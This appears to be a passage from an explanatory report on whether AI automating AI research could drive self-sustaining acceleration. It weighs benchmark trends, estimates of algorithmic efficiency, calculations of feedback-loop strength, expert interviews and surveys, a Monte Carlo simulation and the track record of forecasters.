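One of these broader measures is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into a single score. According to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the best ECI score has grown almost twice as fast since April 2024, when AI companies were beginning to concentrate on reinforcement learning and reasoning models. In the analysis behind Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, two separate straight lines, one for reasoning models and a flatter one for other models, predicted data held back from the fit better than the alternatives, which included a curve that keeps getting steeper. The evidence therefore favours a change to a faster steady pace over continuous acceleration, at least on this scale.

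*nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a discussion thread that is still active, notes that OpenAI's ECI scores began rising about twice as fast in 2024, and that Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Nobody attributed OpenAI's speed-up to coding agents, which weren't good enough at the time. Anthropic's might likewise be an effect of reinforcement learning that arrived a year later. But METR, using internal evidence that outsiders can't see, attributed most of Anthropic's speed-up to AI assistance.

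Another forum member, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models in *dprkay's Shortform* and found that a jump with the large Mythos model, followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before, also fits well. A jump plus a moderate speed-up is a weaker sign of a strong feedback loop than a doubling of the pace, though the graph can't show what caused either.

### How fast algorithms are improving

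To measure the feedback loop, researchers need to know how quickly algorithmic efficiency is growing. Cunningham and colleagues collected several estimates, and Patel and Han (2026) add an experimental one in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They trained small models using combinations of training methods and public text collections from each year between 2019 and 2025. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, and better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. If the two gains multiply, the total is about 44-fold, or 1.9-fold a year.

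| What the estimate covers | Yearly gain in efficiency |
|---|---|
| Pretraining of small models, published 2025 | 1.5-fold |
| Small models in Patel and Han's experiment, 2019–2025 | 1.9-fold |
| Pretraining at the scale of leading models, published 2025 | 2.5-fold |
| Training to the loss of GPT-2, 2019–2026 | 2.5-fold |
| Pretraining, published 2024 | 3-fold |
| All stages of training, published 2025 | 3.5-fold |
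| All stages of training, published 2026 | 10-fold |

The estimates differ partly because they measure different things. Estimates for all stages include reinforcement learning, and estimates at large scale include algorithms that barely help small models. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) illustrates the effect of scale with a hypothetical model design that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in small training runs and 4-fold in runs with 100,000 times as much compute. If researchers discovered such a design early and kept adding compute, its benefit would keep growing even without further discoveries.

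A fixed stock of chips would end that growth. Davidson thinks this hardly weakens the case for a software intelligence explosion, because AI companies probably compare algorithms every few months, and compute changes relatively little in that time. This argument is plausible for figures from inside a company but less reassuring for estimates that cover many years.

Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, writes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that algorithmic progress has contributed more than compute to recent growth in model capabilities. Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations, and outsiders have typically overestimated its training compute. If outsiders think a model took four times as much compute as it did, they underestimate its algorithmic efficiency fourfold.

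This makes it less likely that Anthropic's progress came mainly from larger training runs, but much of it may still have depended on compute, because companies find better algorithms partly by running experiments. Kaplan considers compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI used only 10 percent of its research compute in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments.

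### Calculating the strength of the loop

In September 2026 Cunningham and colleagues used the available estimates to work out whether AI progress could already sustain its own acceleration. They multiply three numbers:

loop strength = returns to research × effect of capability on research × effect of efficiency on capability

Progress accelerates by itself if the result is above 1.

| Number | Meaning | Value |
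|---|---|---|
| Returns to research | doublings of efficiency for each doubling of research effort | 1 |
| Effect of capability on research | proportional rise in research effort for each ECI point | almost no direct evidence |
| Effect of efficiency on capability | ECI points gained when the natural logarithm of efficiency rises by 1 | 6.5 |

Cunningham and colleagues calculate returns to research of 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple every year. Their measure of research effort combines growth in staff, chips for experiments and AI labour, each weighted by its share of spending, but they leave AI labour out of the calculation because its share is unknown and probably still low.

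The figure of 6.5 comes from how ECI scores rise with training compute. It assumes that doubling algorithmic efficiency raises capability as much as doubling compute, which may not be true if many algorithms work better at large scales.

These numbers imply that doubling efficiency raises a model's score by 6.5 × ln 2, or about 4.5 points. If returns to research are 1, a 4.5-point gain must double research effort for the loop to sustain itself. Each point must therefore raise research effort by 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so it would have to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive than Opus 4.7 did.

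For the actual effect, Cunningham and colleagues use the fourfold productivity gain that Anthropic's staff reported. They assume that AI gave no benefit in February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 percent a point, since 1.09 multiplied by itself 16 times is about 4. The natural logarithm of the gain is about 0.087 a point, so

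loop strength = 1 × 0.087 × 6.5 = 0.56

Doubling efficiency would then raise research effort by about 48 percent, less than the 100 percent needed for progress to sustain its own acceleration.

Cunningham and colleagues call the calculation rough, and it has errors in both directions. Staff probably overestimate how much AI helps them. A fourfold gain in human work also produces less than a fourfold gain in research, because research needs chips as well as people.

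However, an average over 16 points can hide a recent increase. Suppose the first ten points raised productivity by 50 percent in total and the last six produced the rest of the fourfold gain. Each of those six would then have raised productivity by about 18 percent, which is enough for self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues think the benefit of each point has probably been rising, so 0.56 is weak evidence about the most recent models.

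### Why Naam finds a much weaker loop

Naam (2026), in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published later the same month, concludes that the loop has a strength of 0.1 to 0.2 and would have to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Naam still expects AI to progress extremely quickly compared with almost any other technology, and admits that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated it.

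Naam's chart of the loop refers to Cunningham and colleagues' model, so the gap probably comes from different inputs. The most likely cause is the effect of capability on research, because that input has the least evidence. The table shows how much two choices about that input change the result. The last two rows assume that human labour makes up a third of research spending, in line with an estimate Cunningham and colleagues cite for the cost of training leading models.

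| Productivity gain over 16 ECI points | Part of research it applies to | Loop strength | Times too weak |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | all | 0.56 | 1.8 |
| Twofold | all | 0.28 | 3.6 |
| Fourfold | one third | 0.19 | 5.3 |
| Twofold | one third | 0.09 | 10.7 |

Applying the gain only to human labour brings the result to the optimistic end of Naam's range. Also replacing the Anthropic staff's estimate with the highest figure from METR's survey brings it just past the pessimistic end.

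Cunningham and colleagues also describe a method that doesn't rely on self-reports and gives the same range as Naam's. Older data on the trade-off between better AI and more AI suggest that improving a system by one ECI point is worth as much as running 15 to 30 percent more copies of it. If running AI researchers takes up a tenth of a company's research spending, one point adds only 1.5 to 3 percent to research effort, which makes the loop strength 0.1 to 0.2. The tenth is an assumption, since there are no public figures for the real share.

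The two results differ mainly over the share of research that AI affects. Cunningham and colleagues' 0.56 is best read as generous, as they say themselves. Naam's range seems closer to what the average gain since early 2025 implies, but it could soon be out of date if companies are rapidly giving AI more of the work.

In Cunningham and colleagues' model, better AI increases the work that AI researchers do, but it doesn't help a company get more out of its experiments. They left that second effect for future work, and TasteVal adds it. Jaffe and Sherburn found that the compute multiplier doubles for every 4.6 ECI points, so each point is equivalent to about 15 percent more compute for experiments. This is almost exactly the rate the loop needs, but it applies only to the share of research spending that goes on experiments designed by AI.

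Suppose a company divides its research spending equally between people, experiments and AI researchers. If AI designs all the experiments and one ECI point is worth 20 percent more AI researchers, the loop strength is about 0.76. If the company stops using people and divides the money equally between experiments and AI researchers, the loop strength rises to 1.14. TasteVal's trend could therefore make the loop strong enough, but in this example only once AI has replaced people. The trend would also have to hold for problems much larger and less tidy than those in the test.

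### Whether the loss record changes the result

Both calculations came out before OpenAI published its loss record. If the sharp fall in loss means that algorithmic efficiency is growing faster than threefold a year, the returns to research may be above 1.

If efficiency grows tenfold a year, the highest estimate in the table of algorithmic progress, and research effort still triples, the returns to research are ln 10 / ln 3, or about 2.1. Cunningham and colleagues' loop strength would then rise from 0.56 to 1.18, enough for self-sustaining acceleration. A loop in Naam's range would rise only to between 0.21 and 0.42, still too weak.

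But research effort may also have been growing faster. If it grew tenfold a year as well, the returns to research would be back at 1 and the loop strength at 0.56. The rapid increase in OpenAI's use of coding AI suggests that effort did grow faster, but doesn't show by how much. The method also assumes steady growth, so a sudden break makes it less reliable.

The loss record doesn't show how fast efficiency grew either, because the public doesn't know how much compute OpenAI used to train each model. Suppose a company normally increases its training compute 4.5-fold a year and its efficiency 3-fold, which together act like a 13.5-fold increase in compute. If the combined increase is 60-fold one year, compute might have grown 20-fold and efficiency the usual 3-fold, or compute the usual 4.5-fold and efficiency more than 13-fold. Under a simple scaling law, loss would fall by the same amount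 in both cases.

If compute grew 20-fold, the company paid for the acceleration by spending more, and the acceleration will end when it can't increase its spending as quickly. If efficiency grew 13-fold, researchers became much more productive. Even that wouldn't prove the acceleration sustains itself, because the company might have bought many more chips for experiments or hired more staff. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's total stock of AI chips is growing about 3.3-fold a year, so the number of chips used for research has probably been growing quickly too.

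A cleaner test would hold chips and staff constant and check whether each new AI system improves its successor by more than the last one did. Repeated improvements in AI aren't enough to show this. Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a survey of self-improving AI systems, that a system can keep getting better while its method of improvement stays the same. A company could run such a test while still buying chips by giving successive models the same research budget and starting point, as TasteVal does on a small scale, and using real training problems instead of ones chosen because they are easy to score.

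## Expert interviews, surveys and forecasts

Much of the evidence on how much AI speeds up AI research is held inside AI companies. People who have seen some of it, or who have a good forecasting record, may know things that published measurements don't cover. Several groups have asked these people what they expect.

### Interviews with 25 researchers

*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports on interviews with 25 of the 182 researchers invited, held in August and September 2025. Seven had published on AI-assisted research or intelligence explosions, eight came from relevant conference workshops, and ten came through personal contacts or other interviewees' recommendations. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics and five worked elsewhere.

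Seventeen experts described a similar path: AI becomes a better programming assistant, then handles parts of research projects, and finally runs whole projects. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks. No more than two rejected the idea that AI could improve itself recursively.

But 16 interviewees gave technical reasons to doubt that growth would be explosive. Eleven mentioned limits on compute and five mentioned data. Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and often expected coming up with ideas to be harder for AI. Two thought AI would easily produce ideas but struggle to tell good ones from bad, which is close to what Anthropic's TASTE test later measured.

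It is somewhat unclear what the interviewees were agreeing on. The definition they heard described each AI system developing the next "faster and better than the last time", producing exponential growth. But if every round were faster and better than the last, growth would be faster than exponential.

Researchers at the companies mostly saw a clear path to automating AI research through gradual improvements, while academics more often thought it would take conceptual breakthroughs. Interviewees gave several explanations for the difference. A former company researcher said that people inside had watched one objection after another turn out to be false. A PhD student said that academics who raise the subject risk being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that people who believe in rapid progress tend to join the companies, and that companies with investors to please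 have a reason to exaggerate.

Inside knowledge and commercial interest both lead company researchers towards the same answer, so it is hard to tell which explains their views. The same is true of the company leaders who signed the September 2026 warning by Chan and colleagues. Former employees are a useful comparison because they have the experience but perhaps less commercial interest. Their views were mixed, but there were only four of them, and some may still own shares.

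Field and colleagues acknowledge that their sample wasn't random. One of them, working alone, identified the themes in the transcripts, and they used Anthropic's Claude to classify participants' positions for the charts.

One company researcher suggested watching for a 40-hour time horizon, then about five doublings away. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra has since reportedly reached about that level, but the disagreement continues.

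### Why the same evidence leaves experts divided

At the July 2025 workshop that Toner and colleagues describe, participants with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off much earlier. They often talked past each other because they had different ideas of how automation would proceed.

| Picture | What happens as AI does more of the research | Likely result |
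|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, and bottlenecks soon give way | Research becomes 10, then 100, then 1,000 times as productive |
| Fizzle | AI does more of the work, but the gains are too small to keep compounding | Abilities level off fairly early |
| Amdahl's law | Some tasks remain beyond AI | Those tasks limit the overall pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps requiring new kinds of human work | Progress may be very fast, but people remain central |

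In all four pictures, AI takes over more of the research at first, so the rapid rise Anthropic reported in AI's share of its research work doesn't show which one is right.

Each side can also explain away evidence that seems to favour the other. When AI models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard, someone expecting slow progress could see this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone expecting fast progress could blame poor software tools, which developers would soon fix. If AI automates more research tasks, those expecting fast progress see the start of an acceleration. The other side replies that these tasks are the easiest to specify and check, so AI is only getting closer to the ones it can't do. Toner and colleagues conclude that an intelligence explosion may be difficult to detect in advance or to rule out.

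A small survey suggests that some evidence could still bring the two sides into agreement. METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025) describes a pilot with the Forecasting Research Institute. Eight experts on AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with excellent records on general forecasting questions, estimated the chance that AI progress would triple in speed. Tripling meant that effective compute (compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) would grow as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024.

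The experts' median answer was 20 percent and the superforecasters' was 8 percent. When asked to suppose that AI had outperformed human researchers on open-ended, month-long research projects, the experts gave 20.5 percent and the superforecasters 18 percent. Many already expected AI to score better than humans on day-long tasks by 2027, so such scores would have given them little new information.

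So a test on long, open-ended projects might settle much of the dispute about speed, although 18 people are too few to be sure. The two groups disagreed far more about the consequences. For each of four extreme events, such as world energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5 percent and the experts' was above 18 percent. The gap remained even when they supposed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast.

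### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has surveyed much larger samples about the intelligence explosion argument, in 2016, 2022 and 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports on the 2023 survey, the latest with published results. The 2,778 participants had recently published in leading AI conferences or journals. Each received only some of the questions, and 299 answered the one about the argument.

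AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) asked participants to read an argument and say how likely they thought it was to be broadly correct. The argument was that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI, and that within five years this loop "could cause technological progress to become more than an order of magnitude faster". The table compares their answers with the 2016 answers reported in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017).

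| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of researchers, 2016 | Share of researchers, 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 81–100% | 12% | 9% |
| 61–80% | 17% | 20% |
| 41–60% | 21% | 24% |
| 21–40% | 24% | 24% |
| 0–20% | 26% | 23% |

The median answer was "about even" in all three rounds, although researchers came to expect machines that outperform people at every task 13 years sooner. Their forecast moved from 2060 to 2047 between 2022 and 2023, after the release of ChatGPT.

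The question is hard to interpret, partly because of the word "could". Someone who is certain the loop could have this effect, but doubts that it will, might reasonably choose either the top or the bottom row. The question is also about technology in general, so a researcher who expected only AI research to become ten times faster might give a low answer.

Another group of participants answered a clearer version of the question. Assuming that machines become able to do every task better and more cheaply than people, the median researcher saw a 20 percent chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years of that point, and an 80 percent chance within thirty years.

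Other results show how much the wording can matter. When researchers were asked for the year by which machines would have a 50 percent chance of outperforming people at every task, their combined answer was 17 years away. When they were asked for the probability by fixed future years, the combined answer was 34 years away. The combined forecast for machines that could do every job was 2116, almost 70 years later than the forecast for every task, although the two milestones seem nearly the same.

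Only 15 percent of the researchers contacted took part, and those with more than 1,000 citations were less likely to do so. Grace and colleagues also warn that their participants are experts in AI but have no known skill at forecasting. All the answers predate the coding agents that AI companies now use in their research, so the survey reflects opinion in 2023 better than opinion today.

Even a newer survey can mislead if readers misunderstand the question. In November 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute reported that experts saw a 23 percent chance of a "rapid" AI scenario by 2030. A commenter on *Introducing LEAP*, a post about the expert panel, objected that the experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that this scenario best matched reality, not how likely the scenario was. The institute corrected its report.

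### A simulation built from judgements

Surveys rarely record how respondents reached their answers. Davidson and Houlden's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Forethought, 2025) instead splits the question into separate estimates and combines them in a simulation. The simulation starts when AI has fully automated AI research. Each human researcher is replaced by 30 equally able AI systems that think 30 times as fast, and the stock of chips stays fixed.

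Four uncertain quantities determine what happens next.

| Quantity | Low | Middle | High | Main basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial speed-up of software progress | 2-fold | 8-fold | 32-fold | researchers' guesses and a simple economic model |
| Returns to research | 0.4 | 1.2 | 3.6 | data on computer vision, heavily adjusted |
| Years of AI progress left before software reaches its limit | 6 | 11 | 16 | comparison with human learning, and guesswork |
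| Doublings of research speed when parallel labour doubles | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.6 | assumptions |

None of these comes directly from data. One source for the initial speed-up was a survey of five researchers, whose estimates for AI progress as a whole ranged from twofold to twentyfold. To estimate returns to research, Davidson and Houlden started with the computer vision estimate of 1.4, raised it to about 4 in two adjustments, then lowered it to 1.2 in three more.

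The computer picks a random value for each quantity from its range, calculates the resulting progress and repeats this many times. In 57 percent of runs, at least three years of AI progress happened within one year, and in 18 percent at least ten years did. Davidson and Houlden round these figures to 60 and 20 percent. A "year of progress" is about a tenfold increase in effective compute, the recent annual pace, so three years means a thousandfold increase. They assume that software caused only half of recent progress, so with no new chips, three years of overall progress requires six years' worth of software progress.

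The 60 percent depends mostly on the guess about the initial speed-up. If software progress became six times as fast on the first day and stayed that fast, one year would bring six years of software progress, which is enough. Davidson and Houlden's chosen range gives about a 60 percent chance that the initial speed-up is at least sixfold. The table makes the same comparison for their other results. Ten years of progress in one year would require a 20-fold initial speed-up, which has a 17 percent chance, and a software limit at least ten years away, which has a 60 percent chance. The chance of both is about 10 percent.

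| Progress and time taken | Simulation | If the initial speed lasted until the limit |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 years in one year | 57% | 60% |
| At least 10 years in one year | 18% | 10% |
| At least 3 years in four months | 41% | 21% |
| At least 10 years in four months | 12% | 0% |

A run can reach three years of progress while research is slowing down, so the 60 percent is not the probability of self-sustaining acceleration. Acceleration matters much more for the extreme outcomes. Davidson and Houlden separately estimate the probability of self-sustaining acceleration, at least at first, at also about 60 percent, based on their range for returns to research.

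They also tried a version in which AI takes over research gradually. This version starts earlier, so they assumed higher returns and a more distant limit. The results were 59 percent for three years and 32 percent for ten. They say they don't put much faith in the specific numbers. The simulation dates from August 2025, so it doesn't use the newer evidence from TasteVal or OpenAI's record of pretraining loss.

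All these probabilities assume that full automation has already happened. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts the chance of that by the end of 2028 at just under 30 percent, up from an earlier estimate of about 15 percent. Someone who accepted both that estimate and the one for full automation leading to three years of progress in one year would put the chance that full automation arrives by then and has that effect at roughly one in six.

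These studies come from a fairly small circle of people. Raymond Douglas, who helped write the interview study, and Ryan Greenblatt and Ashwin Acharya, who helped write the workshop report, reviewed Forethought's simulation. Davidson and Houlden also used estimates from the *AI 2027* team, whose scenario of very rapid AI progress Field and colleagues discussed with their interviewees. Reviewers can disagree with what they review, but agreement among these studies is weaker evidence than agreement among the same number of independent studies would be.

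### How accurate forecasters have been

Recent forecasts of what AI can do have often been too low. In a study published in September 2025, both experts and superforecasters had underestimated AI progress on three standard tests (MATH, MMLU and QuaLITY), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*.

In late 2025 the institute asked its panel about a test of very hard programming problems. The median expert predicted a best score of 14 percent in 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33 percent soon after the survey closed. A reader pointed out that the score meant solving 5 of 15 problems, and that earlier models had solved 3 between them. The jump in ability was therefore smaller than it looks from the scores, but the 33 percent score still came about five years earlier than the median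 expert predicted.

People who expected rapid progress have made more accurate forecasts. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* checked the predictions of 421 people, half of whom expected AI to surpass humans at every task by 2030.

| Forecast for the end of 2025 | Median prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research problems) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
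| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 62% | 82% |
| Combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The forecasters made close predictions for two tests, guessed too high on one and too low on two, and underestimated revenue by almost half. Those who expected AI to surpass humans by 2030 were no more accurate than the rest.

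Some prominent long-range forecasts have been much too early. Good expected an ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth century. In 1988 Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, and in 1999 he changed the date to 2040, according to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025). The project, which also produced *AI 2027*, regularly revises its own dates. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. He was forecasting when there would be an AI that a leading company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

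The recent underestimates are a good reason to expect AI to take over research tasks sooner than the older surveys suggest. They are much weaker evidence that progress would then keep accelerating, because most of the forecasts checked so far concern test scores and revenue. The forecasts in METR's pilot address acceleration more directly, but nobody can fully score them until the end of 2028.
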